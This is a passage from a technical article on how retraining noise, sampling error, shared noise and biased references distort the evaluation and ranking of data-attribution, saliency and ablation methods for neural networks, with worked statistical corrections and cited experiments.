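The correction removes the second term without extra seeds. R can stay at two, the minimum for estimating the variance between seeds, while all the additional budget goes into new subsets. The error then falls in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many retrainings.

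The CIFAR-10 results followed this pattern. Uncorrected scores plateaued at the levels the attenuation formula predicts, and they remained biased even with 20 seeds per subset. The two-seed correction greatly reduced this bias. On QNLI and WikiText-2, where there is less noise, the plateaus were closer to the true score and most of the error came from having few subsets.

The best split is different when the retrained models are used to build an attribution method rather than score one, because noise in the training labels averages out when one function is fitted to thousands of them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model once on each of 10,000 subsets. They then trained a text encoder to predict which of two subsets gave the lower loss on a test example. They ignored pairs whose normalised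 losses differed by less than 0.1, because noise could easily have reversed the order. On four unseen datasets, the encoder's average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method they tested. Training on more subsets does not remove noise in the reference losses, which still lowers the encoder's measured LDS.

### Randomness in the attribution method

The second source of error is randomness in the attribution method. TRAK, for example, treats the network as a linear function of its parameters and uses a random projection to reduce the dimension of its gradients. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that the linear approximation introduces a substantial error but still lets researchers tell highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. If the projection keeps too few dimensions, researchers can lose this ability.

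Park and colleagues average TRAK's scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset. They argue that training data cannot, by definition, explain differences caused by the seed. Averaging usually raises the LDS, but each extra model requires another training run, so it helps to know the gain in advance.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-to-signal ratio of a method's scores, which their forecast requires, from differences between runs. If two independent runs predict the outputs for the same subsets, subtracting one set of predictions from the other cancels the part they share, so the variance of the difference across subsets is twice the noise variance of one run. With this estimate, two runs were enough to predict the LDS of averages over more runs to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and to within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK with a single model per run is noisier,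 and its forecast on CIFAR-10 needed five runs.

Adding more training subsets does not make up for having few runs of the method. The predictions for all subsets come from the same runs, so an unusual run shifts every prediction.

### Too few subsets

The third error arises even if the outputs and the scores contain no noise. The Spearman correlation computed from M subsets is, on average, closer to zero than the correlation over all possible subsets. Its bias is

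3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1),

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that both quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the roughly normal data in these experiments, τ is smaller than ρ when both are positive, so the bias is negative. For a true ρ of 0.50, τ is about 0.35. The Spearman correlation is then too low by about 0.005 with 100 subsets, 0.014 with 32, and 0.09 with four.

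These amounts are small compared with how much the correlation for one test example would vary. But LDS averages over up to 2,000 test examples, which reduces this variation but not the bias. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, bias was the larger part of the error.

Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that Hoeffding published in 1948:

corrected Spearman = ((M + 1)·ρ̂ − 3·τ̂)/(M − 2),

where ρ̂ and τ̂ are the values measured on the M subsets. In the invented example, the means and the summed scores disagree only about the order of A and C, so ρ̂ is 0.80. Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so τ̂ is 4/6. The formula gives (5 × 0.80 − 3 × 4/6)/2 = 1.0. That is obviously not a believable estimate from four subsets. The formula is right only on average, and it becomes useful when thousands of test examples go into the mean.

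Vary and colleagues tested the corrected LDS on CIFAR-10, measuring its error against the score on all 300 subsets in the bank. Its typical error was 3.2% with four subsets, and with 32 subsets it was as accurate as the ordinary LDS with 96. This test averaged the outputs over all 40 seeds, which isolates the error from having few subsets. They found similar gains with five seeds and other attribution methods. They measured the threefold saving in subsets separately from the saving in seeds, so the two factors can't simply be multiplied.

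### Where the corrections can fail

The conversion from Pearson to Spearman correlations assumes joint normality, which did not hold equally well on all three tasks. Averaging over more seeds made the data more normal on CIFAR-10 but less normal on WikiText-2, which suggests that the true effects on WikiText-2 are not normally distributed and that noise had partly hidden this.

The error bounds assume that each subset has its own independent seeds, but the WikiText-2 bank reuses the same 20 seeds for all 400 subsets, following an existing software implementation. A seed that shifts the output by the same amount on every subset does not affect the correlation, and Vary and colleagues subtract this shift before estimating the noise. However, a seed can also have related effects on different subsets without shifting them all equally, and then the subsets are not independent observations.

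To guard against low reliability, the correction also uses a floor for the estimated variance of the true effects, set in the experiments at a quarter of the observed variance. The correction can therefore at most double a Pearson correlation. When λ/R is above 3, doubling is not enough, and the corrected score stays too low. For CIFAR-10 with two seeds, λ/R is about 1.7 for the median test example, so the floor matters mainly for examples whose ratio is at least 1.75 times the median.

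The "noise-free" scores used as the standard in these tests were also estimates. Vary and colleagues computed them by applying the same kind of correction to held-out seeds, so the tests would miss any error that the correction makes every time. The size of the savings also depends on the noise. All the models were small by current standards (the largest has 124 million parameters), and the results don't show how large the savings would be for a large language model trained from scratch.

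### Attributing the whole distribution of trained models

LDS treats the variation between seeds as a nuisance and concerns only how training data change the average output. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this variation is part of what a training set determines. In their view, training draws one model at random from a distribution, and attribution should explain how the training data affect that distribution.

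One approach is to define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of a model's outputs when it is trained with and without that example. The difference can be a change in the mean, which averaging over seeds estimates, or a change in the variance. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

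These definitions can pick out different examples. In a small artificial task where a network learns a curve from points, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of separately trained models vary much more. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then searched the MNIST handwritten digits for training images whose removal was predicted to change an output's variance a lot but its mean very little. Retraining without those images confirmed the prediction. An LDS computed from averaged outputs would give a method almost no credit for finding them.

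To make such predictions without retraining, the method trains several models on the full data and differentiates through each training run (unrolled differentiation) to estimate where the run would have ended without the example. Comparing the actual and estimated endpoints gives the change in the distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and for long training, influence functions approximate this procedure even if the loss is not convex, which helps explain why they can work for neural networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the same view to large language models.

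*DAUNCE* instead uses the variation between models to compute attribution scores. Pan and colleagues fine-tune many copies of a model on random subsets with random changes to the training objective, and record each copy's loss on every example. A training example and a test example get a high score if their losses rise and fall together across the copies. On CIFAR-10, the LDS of this method was higher than that of TRAK and about the same as that of a strong version of influence functions. The method needs only the losses, so Pan and colleagues could apply it to OpenAI's GPT models, whose weights are not public.

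The quantity that matters depends on the use. A developer who will retrain on an edited dataset cares about the average outcome, and may also want the next run to be predictable. Someone asking about one deployed model cares about neither, because its seed is already fixed. Ilyas and colleagues say that their method describes the class of models a training procedure produces, not any individual model.

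Checking claims about the spread of outputs takes many more retrainings than checking claims about the mean. If outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five runs has a standard error of about 71% of its value, and with 100 runs it is still 14%. With 100 runs that include an example and 100 that leave it out, the estimated change in variance has a standard error of about 20%, so only examples that change the variance by roughly 40% or more would be detectable.

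## Can noise hide or reverse a real difference between two methods?

Noise often hides a real difference between two methods, and sometimes it puts them in the wrong order. If the noise affects every test case equally, it shrinks the gap but leaves the better method ahead on average. The order can reverse when some test cases are much noisier than others, or when a method's scores contain the same random errors as the reference.

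### When the noise is the same everywhere

Suppose method A has a true correlation of 0.60 with the ablation effects and method B has 0.50, and the noise variance is three times the variance of the true effects. The attenuation formula divides both correlations by √(1 + 3) = 2, so the methods score 0.30 and 0.25 on average. A is still ahead, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10.

The smaller gap is harder to detect. Suppose a researcher tests both methods on 200 neurons drawn at random from a large model, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80. The standard error of the difference between the two correlations is about 0.037 without noise and 0.043 with it. Noise therefore reduces the gap from 2.7 standard errors to 1.2. B would come out ahead by chance in about one experiment in 300 without noise, and in about one in eight with it.

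Dividing both scores by the noise ceiling, here 0.50, gives back the original 0.60 and 0.50. This doubles both the gap and its standard error, so the gap is still 1.2 standard errors wide. The correction helps a researcher compare the size of the gap with results from other references, but it adds no evidence that the gap exists.

Basavaraj and Kumar tried to predict their edit's effect on the loss with two statistics, the cosine similarity and the excess cosine, which adjusts the cosine similarity for earlier positions. The table gives the measured and corrected Spearman correlations they report between each statistic and the measured effects.

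| Model | Cosine, measured | Excess, measured | Cosine, corrected | Excess, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.462 | 0.279 | 0.519 | 0.313 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.231 | 0.292 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.025 | 0.249 | −0.034 | 0.342 |

The missing Spearman–Brown step makes the corrected values somewhat too large, but it affects both statistics equally. Within each model the divisors are almost identical (0.890 and 0.891 in GPT-2), so the correction can't change which statistic scores higher. In Pythia-160M, the correction widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.06, but it doesn't make the gap any more certain. The measured gap is only about half the standard error of a single correlation across 144 heads.

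Enough noise can hide the differences between methods. In *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) scored the same methods on a small neural network in two ways, by comparison with the effects of leaving out single training examples and by LDS. TRAK with 50 models was clearly the best method by LDS, but no method did well on the single-example test. Retraining noise is a likely reason. The single-example test did separate the methods on a logistic regression model, for which training has a single best solution.

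### When some test cases are noisier than others

Benchmarks usually average a method's score over many test cases, such as prompts, images or tasks. In this invented example, half the cases have a noise-to-signal ratio of three and the other half have no noise.

| | Noisy cases | Clean cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, true | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Method A, measured | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
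| Method B, true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Method B, measured | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Method A is better on average, but method B gets the higher score. The noise halves the scores on exactly the cases where A is better, so A loses more than B. Testing on more cases would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

Three repeats per case would be just enough to put A ahead again, at 0.433 against 0.427. The researcher can also divide each group's scores by that group's own ceiling before averaging. Dividing the final averages by one common ceiling does not help, because it scales both averages by the same factor.

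A reversal like this can happen only when one method is better on the noisy cases, the other is better on the clean ones, and their true averages are close. With these scores, the order reverses only if the noisy cases make up between 40% and 57% of the total.

Noise differs a lot between real test cases. The median noise-to-signal ratio of one retraining was 3.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on QNLI, so a method that does especially well on CIFAR-10 is at a disadvantage in an average over both. Basavaraj and Kumar's table shows a milder version of this effect. Averaged over the three models, the cosine scores 0.20 and the excess cosine 0.24 before the correction, and 0.24 and 0.32 after it. The order stays the same but the gap nearly doubles, because the cosine did best in GPT-2, where the measured effects were the most reliable.

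Differences in the methods' own noise can also change their ranking. On logistic regression, Deng and colleagues found that TRAK scored below influence functions with one model, but did about as well with 10 or 50. Both rankings are valid, but the first applies to someone who can use only one model and the second to someone who can use 50.

### When the scores share the reference's noise

The attenuation formula assumes that the noise in the scores is independent of the noise in the reference. If a researcher computes both from the same random draws, this assumption fails, and a method can get credit for matching the reference's errors.

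In the extreme case, a method measures the ablation effects on the same prompts as the reference, so it reproduces every number, noise included, and scores 1.00. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true effects, a method that predicts the true effects exactly would score 0.71. Against a second reference measured on new prompts, the method that copied the first reference would score 0.50.

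Real methods match the noise only partly. Let u be the noise-to-signal ratio of the averaged reference, ρₜ the correlation of a method's scores with the true effects, and ρₑ their correlation with the errors in the reference. The expected score is

(ρₜ + ρₑ·√u) / √(1 + u).

With u = 1, a method with ρₜ = 0.60 and ρₑ = 0 scores 0.42. A worse method, with ρₜ = 0.50 and ρₑ = 0.20, scores 0.49 and appears better. On new data its ρₑ would be zero, and its score would drop to 0.35.

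Shared noise can even push a method's score above the noise ceiling, so a score above the ceiling is a useful warning. It isn't proof, because the estimated ceiling may be too low. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for four estimators that neuroscientists commonly use and tested the predictions in simulations. They found that existing estimators underestimate the true ceiling, each in different settings. Measuring the reference again on new draws can distinguish the two explanations, because the score will fall if shared noise inflated it and stay about the same if the ceiling estimate was too low.

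The remedy is to compute the scores and the reference from separate data. Deng and colleagues train 100 models for each benchmark setting, using the first 50 to compute attribution scores and the last 50 for the LDS. A researcher working with prompts can compute gradients on half of them and ablation effects on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. Vary and colleagues also separate the data when they test their corrections, using 200 random splits of the 40 CIFAR-10 seeds into 20 for the estimates and 20 for the reference. For one curve they needed all 40 seeds, so the estimates and the reference shared seeds. They note that the spread around that curve reflects only the choice of training subsets.

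Selecting components also uses the data, so Huang picked the top five heads of GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and measured them on another. Their mean effect was larger than that of almost every draw in two sets of 1,000 random draws of control heads (p = 0.001 for each set). Reusing the first set of prompts would probably have done little harm here, because the ranking of all 144 heads had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between the two sets. Reusing prompts would matter much more with a reliability of 0.42, as in Pythia-160M.

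Tuning a method's settings on the reference is a subtler form of the same problem. The *dattri* benchmark reports each method's best result from a small grid of settings. Influence functions had up to six settings, TRAK had two projection sizes, and the simplest gradient methods had nothing to tune. The best of six equally good settings would score up to about 1.3 standard errors too high, and less if the settings' errors are similar. TRAK won most comparisons with one of the shortest lists of settings, so tuning can't explain its lead, though it could explain which of two methods with nearly equal scores came out ahead.

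### Testing the difference directly

The simplest way to reduce noise in a comparison is to test both methods on the same cases against the same reference, then analyse the difference between their scores on each case. If an unusual prompt or random variation in retraining lowers both scores, most of that error cancels in the difference.

Basavaraj and Kumar's eight-seed experiment used this design. For each seed they trained three versions of a language model with about 51 million parameters: one unmodified, one that could apply their edit to every attention head, and a control that could remove an arbitrary fixed direction instead. Within a seed, all three versions had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order. The real edit lowered the validation loss by an average of 0.0029 nats, a significant difference (p = 0.002). The eight differences had a standard deviation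 of 0.0018, so the standard error was 0.0018/√8, or about 0.0006. The control raised the loss by 0.0011 nats, which was not significant (p = 0.20).

A significant result for the real edit and a non-significant one for the control do not establish that the real edit is better, because two methods can fall just on either side of the threshold while differing by almost nothing. Basavaraj and Kumar therefore compared the two edits directly, seed by seed, and found that the real edit's loss was 0.0040 nats lower (p = 0.0018). Likewise, if attribution method A significantly beats a random baseline and method B does not, researchers still have to test A against B.

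A non-significant difference can mean that the methods are equal or that the experiment was too small. The minimum detectable difference helps to separate these. It is the true difference that an experiment would find significant 80% of the time, and Basavaraj and Kumar approximate it as

2.9 × σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n the number of pairs. For the real edit it was 0.0018 nats, well below the measured 0.0029. For the control it was 0.0022, about twice the measured 0.0011, so the experiment could easily have missed a small harm from the control. Detecting a harm of 0.0011 would take about 33 seeds. The whole experiment cost $15.58 for 24 training runs, so 33 seeds with two versions each would cost about $43 at the same rate.

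The factor of 2.9 is slightly too small for eight pairs. For large samples the factor is 2.8, the sum of the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level and the 0.84 needed for 80% of experiments to exceed that threshold. With eight pairs, uncertainty in the standard deviation raises the factor to about 3.3. The minimum detectable difference for the real edit is then about 0.0021, which is still below the measured effect.

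### Choosing the unit to resample

All of these tests assume that the paired differences are independent. This assumption is easy to violate in data attribution, because an LDS can use up to 2,000 test examples, all evaluated on the same retrained models. Vary and colleagues note that this correlates the noise across examples. If one run produces an overconfident model, it can shift the outputs for hundreds of examples together.

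Even a weak correlation matters with so many examples. If the errors in 2,000 paired differences have a standard deviation of σ and correlate with each other at κ, the standard error of their mean is

σ·√((1 + 1,999κ)/2,000).

This is 0.022σ when κ = 0 and 0.225σ, about ten times as large, when κ = 0.05. A bootstrap that resamples test examples would give 0.022σ and make almost any gap look significant.

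The researcher should instead resample the training subsets, keeping each subset together with all the models trained on it, and recompute both methods' scores every time. Vary and colleagues use a jackknife. They divide the subsets at random into 20 groups, recompute the result with each group left out in turn, and get a standard error from how much the 20 results differ. They apply this to one of their own estimates, but it works just as well for the difference between two methods. It also avoids the ties that a bootstrap creates in rank correlations when it draws the same subset twice.

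The right unit is different for other kinds of ablation:

- For the heads of one particular model, the unit is the prompt. If the claim covers new ways of wording the task, it is the template, because prompts from one template tend to err together.
- For neurons sampled from a large model, both the neurons and the prompts are samples, and the researcher has to resample both.
- For the steps of a chain of thought, it is the whole text, since neighbouring steps share runs.

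If the attribution method is itself random, its score can also vary from run to run. Resampling 300 training subsets while keeping one run of the method measures how well that run did, and the next run may do worse.

### More repeats or more cases?

With a fixed amount of compute, a researcher can measure a few components precisely or many components roughly. The example of methods A and B can be worked through in full. Let a and b be their expected correlations with the noisy reference, s the correlation between their scores, and n the number of neurons. For roughly normal data and large n, the standard error of the difference is √(V/n), where

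V = (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² − 2k,

k = s(1 − a² − b²) − ½ab(1 − a² − b² − s²).

1. One ablation per neuron gives a = 0.30 and b = 0.25, with s = 0.80 as before.
2. Then k is 0.670 and V is 0.367.
3. For 80% power, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, so n = 2.8² × V/gap² = 7.84 × 0.367/0.0025, or about 1,150 neurons.

Pairing, or testing both methods on the same neurons, greatly reduces the number of neurons needed. If each method were tested on its own sample, the term with k would drop out and each sample would need about 5,400 neurons. Pairing helps less when the methods disagree more. If their scores correlated at 0.30 instead of 0.80, the researcher would need about 3,900 neurons.

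Repeating each ablation raises a and b, and the calculation gives the following numbers.

| Ablations per neuron | Expected gap | Neurons needed | Total ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 680 | 1,360 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.093 | 260 | 5,200 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 210 | – |

Ablating new neurons is a better use of compute than repeating ablations on the same ones, although the gap looks smallest with a single ablation. Two ablations per neuron are a sensible minimum, because a researcher needs them to estimate the noise and notice when some cases are much noisier than others.

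Repeated measurements become more useful when there are no new cases to test. GPT-2 small, for example, has only 144 heads. If researchers treat these as a sample from heads in general, they would detect this gap only about 63% of the time, even with perfect measurements. If the claim is only about these 144 heads, the choice of heads adds no sampling error, and testing on enough prompts will show which method is better.

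Repeats are also useful when each new case takes a lot of work to set up. The most efficient number of repeats per case is √(c·v), where c is the work of preparing a case divided by the work of one repeat, and v is the noise variance of one repeat's difference divided by the variance of the true differences between cases. For example, if writing and attributing a new reasoning text takes as much work as nine repeats, and v is 4, the best choice is six repeats per text.

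### How stable are rankings of image attribution methods?

Some of the most discouraging evidence about comparing methods comes from image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image for its contribution to the classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four ways to make such maps, plus an edge detector that ignores the model. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a network with 86% accuracy.

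One of their reference measurements deletes up to 100 pixels in order of their scores, most important first, and averages the drop in the predicted probability. Another deletes 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlates the drops with the scores. For each measurement, they ranked the five methods on every image and computed how well the rankings agreed across images, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and theirs ranged from 0.04 to 0.48.

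Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered the highest agreement value from 0.48 to 0.22. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness may be the cause, but it can't be the full explanation, because random colours raised agreement when the least important pixels were deleted first.

The average ranking can be reliable even when α is low, because α describes how well the ranking on one image predicts the ranking on another. If one treats α as the reliability of a single image's ranking, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.99 for the average over 100 images when α is 0.48. Even when α is 0.04, the average over 10,000 images has a reliability above 0.99. This is consistent with the study's finding that the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals although scores varied widely from image to image. The benchmark can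 therefore establish which method is better on average, but it gives little guidance on which one to trust for the next image.

The best method depended on the replacement colour. It was the gradient multiplied by the pixel value when the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, when the replacements were random colours. The intervals were narrow in both cases, so more images would not resolve the disagreement.

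Later studies found more consistent rankings in some settings. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, compared eight methods on two networks. They arranged four images in a grid, two from the target class and two from other classes, and measured what share of each method's positive scores fell on the target-class images. They did not ablate anything, so replacement noise did not affect their results.

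| Images in the grid | α, ResNet50 | α, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Agreement on the methods' ranking depends on how much the methods really differ on the images, much as reliability depends on the spread of true effects. When the network can barely tell two breeds apart, no method can point to the right dog, and their ranking is mostly chance. The ranking also changed with the network. LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image, ranked first on average for ResNet50 but fifth for VGG11.

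Rankings can also agree for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. On the dog breeds, rankings of the four methods that give both positive and negative scores agreed almost perfectly (0.98 for ResNet50) when they were based on a measure that penalises negative scores on the target class. Agreement was only 0.24 when the rankings were based on the share of positive scores on the right images. One of the four methods, B-cos, hardly ever gives negative scores, so it does well on the first measure whatever the image contains.

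*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compares rankings of methods across whole benchmarks instead of single images. It ranks 14 methods and two baselines, a random map and an edge detector, on 15 combinations of dataset and network. For the deletion test, which blacks out pixels in order of importance, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings from two combinations was 0.24, so about 62% of pairs of methods were in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The test also gave the random map a slightly better average score than GradCAM, a widely used method, and ranked the random map last in only two of the 15 combinations.

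Their own test changes every pixel by one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that most hurts the classifier, and then undoes the changes in order of importance. It ranked the random map last every time, and the average correlation rose to 0.47, or agreement on about 73% of pairs. Part of this consistency may arise because the test uses the network's gradient to choose the changes, and the two methods it ranked highest, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, are also gradient maps.

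Rankings may also differ between networks because methods really work better on some networks than others, as Fresz and colleagues found with LIME. Repeating the test on the same network with new images would separate these real differences from noise, since only noise would change the ranking on that network.

### Error bars in a data attribution benchmark

The evidence from data attribution is more reassuring. Deng and colleagues measured how much LDS scores vary in two settings, a small network that reads handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs. First they trained the models to be attributed with five different seeds and used the same training subsets to score the methods on each. Then they kept those models fixed and scored the methods on five independent sets of subsets. The error bars were small in both tests, except for methods with an LDS close to zero.

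A method like TRAK, which led most others by a large margin, is therefore unlikely to have won by chance in these settings. The order of the methods that scored near zero is not informative. This applies to much of the harder half of the benchmark, where only TRAK with several models scored well on music and text generation, though Deng and colleagues did not compute error bars for those tasks.

The error bars are standard errors of the mean of five repeats, so a single run of the benchmark would vary about 2.2 times as much as they show. Each test varies only one of the two sources of randomness, so a researcher has to add the variances to get the uncertainty from both.

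Small error bars also don't rule out attenuation. The benchmark trains one model on each of 50 subsets, and retraining noise lowers every method's score by the same proportion each time. At the noise-to-signal ratio that Vary and colleagues measured for ten-class CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score below 0.50 with one model per subset, and repeating the benchmark with new subsets would give nearly the same low score. This may not affect the ranking of the methods, but the LDS would understate how accurate the best of them are.

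## When is the reference wrong rather than noisy?

A noise ceiling comes from differences between repeats, so bias does not affect it.

A third term in the measurement model makes this precise. Let the measured effect of component *i* be

yᵢ = tᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is the true effect, eᵢ the noise and bᵢ the bias. More repeats shrink eᵢ but leave tᵢ + bᵢ as it is, so the estimated ceiling rises towards 1 however large the bias is. If the bias is unrelated to the true effects, a method that predicts those effects perfectly still has a correlation of at most

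1/√(1 + σ_b²/σ_t²),

where σ_b² and σ_t² are the variances of the bias and of the true effects across components. With equal variances the limit is 0.71. Dividing by a ceiling of 1 would leave it at 0.71, and the researcher would blame the method.

Bias in the reference distorts its correlation with a method's scores only if the bias differs between components, because adding a constant to every effect leaves the correlation unchanged. Such bias can also favour one method over another, since a method with the same bias gets a higher correlation by matching it. Testing on new prompts exposes noise shared by the method and the reference, but not shared bias.

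### An ablation that repeated exactly and removed the wrong thing

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads, and each head computes 64 numbers at every position in the text. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection. Each of the 768 numbers in the result can therefore depend on all twelve heads.

Researchers ablate a head with a hook, a function that edits the model's activations while the model runs. Huang audited a program whose hook edited the whole layer's output, after the projection had mixed the heads together. The hook set 64 of these mixed activations to zero as if they belonged to one head, which removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the target head's in place. The correct hook sets the head's own 64 activations to zero before the projection.

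Across the 144 heads, the faulty effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.057 and a Spearman correlation of 0.110 with the correct ones. None of the five heads with the largest faulty effects were among the five with the largest correct effects. The two versions differed by 0.067 nats per head on average, more than twice the 0.029 nats that Huang measured for heads picked at random. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001.

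Rerunning the experiment did not reveal the error, because the reruns reproduced the faulty effects byte for byte. A method that matched the correct effects exactly would have scored about 0.06 against the faulty ones. A test of the code catches such an error. Before each experiment, Huang's program checks on a small model that the hook zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output.

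### What controls can establish

A poor output measure can also make a reference repeatable but useless. GPT-2 small got all the addition problems wrong, so accuracy would give every head an effect of exactly zero on every run. Log-probability can still fall. It averaged −7.44 nats on addition, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06% for the right answer, and −0.83 nats on copying. But since the model couldn't do the addition problems to begin with, a fall from 0.06% can't mean that it has lost that skill.

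Huang compared the five most important copying heads with two sets of controls. On new prompts, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. For 1,000 random draws of five heads, the average was 0.029, and 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation might disrupt everything that follows, so Huang drew another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, leaving those heads out. The average was still only 0.051. These controls required no extra runs because Huang had already measured all 144 heads.

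The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for other tasks too. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the addition problems by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the drop on copying. The remaining difference of 0.139 nats was larger than that of most random draws (p = 0.078). Huang then committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274) but the advantage over both sets of controls held (p = 0.001 each). In DistilGPT2, the heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

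For GPT-2, these effects are a sound reference for whether a head affects copying, but a poor one for whether it specialises in copying. An attribution method could agree with them perfectly and still pick out heads whose removal harms the model in general.

### Activations the model never meets

Huang notes that even the correct hook has a weakness, because heads never output exactly zero during training. Some of the measured effect may come from how unusual the zeros are rather than from the loss of what the head computes.

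*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of ablating a component. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input, while spoofing adds false information through the replacement value. That value can make the model treat one input as another, or it can conflict with what the remaining components carry and push later layers into states that never occurred in training. An ablation meant to measure importance should capture only deletion.

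Their remedy is to replace a component with the constant that does the least damage. Let g(*a*) be the average loss when the component outputs the constant *a* on every input, where the loss measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. Optimal ablation uses the value *a*\* that makes g smallest, which gradient descent can find. Now take any other replacement that does not depend on the input, such as zero, the mean, or the component's activation on a random other input. Its loss is an average of g over the values it uses, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

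average of g(*a*) ≥ g(*a*\*).

Both replacements delete all information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between them to spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task of naming a recipient, the optimal effect for the median component was 11% of the effect with zeros, 33% of the effect with means and 18% of the effect with activations from random prompts. By this account, almost nine tenths of a typical effect measured with zeros came from spoofing.

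Suppose a head always outputs the same signal, which causes later layers to produce a name. Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the best constant, which is that same signal, so the measured effect is zero even though the model can't do the task without the signal. This is an error only if the researcher wants to count information that never varies.

Another approach keeps the usual replacement and flags suspicious results. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that can compute the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and the activations on ordinary inputs. This distance accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. A distant activation with little effect is probably harmless, but if it has a large effect, the intervention may have triggered some unrelated part of the model.

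### When later layers make up for the loss

Spoofing makes effects too large. Compensation by other parts of the model makes them too small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a language model with seven billion parameters, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. Their procedure was:

1. Run the intact model and translate each layer's output directly into a contribution to the score (logit) of the most likely next word.
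2. Replace the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 prompts, because the effect varies a lot from one to the next.
3. Translate every layer's output again, and compare the contributions before and after.

In one example, ablating layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the most likely word's score. After the ablation they lowered it less, which also hid part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, so dropout can't explain why it learned to compensate.

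Suppose layer A contributes 2.0 to the score of the right word. When a researcher ablates it, layer B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.7, so the score falls by only 0.8. The measured effect is 0.8 on every run. This correctly measures how much worse the model does without layer A, but it understates layer A's contribution in normal operation by 60%.

Conversely, ablating a backup part alone makes it look unimportant. Layer B, for example, does little while layer A works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small for the task of naming a recipient. It ranked heads by their effects with other heads already ablated, and compared this with the usual ranking by single ablations, scoring both by area under the curve.

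| Replacement value | Single ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 ± 0.007 |
| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 ± 0.011 |
| Random values with the usual mean and spread | 0.699 ± 0.018 |
| Mean | 0.753 ± 0.008 |

Co-ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements. The ± values show variation over four sets of prompts. Single ablation with zeros was thus among the most stable measurements in the comparison and the least accurate. Testing all pairs of the 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, so co-ablation is practical mainly when the researcher already suspects which heads have backups.

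### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the final score without passing through any later layer. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes everything that later layers do with that output. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

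Many attribution methods estimate direct effects. Direct logit attribution, for example, takes the dot product of a head's output with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one at the end of the model. If the reference consists of total effects, such a method can score low even if its estimates of direct effects are exact.

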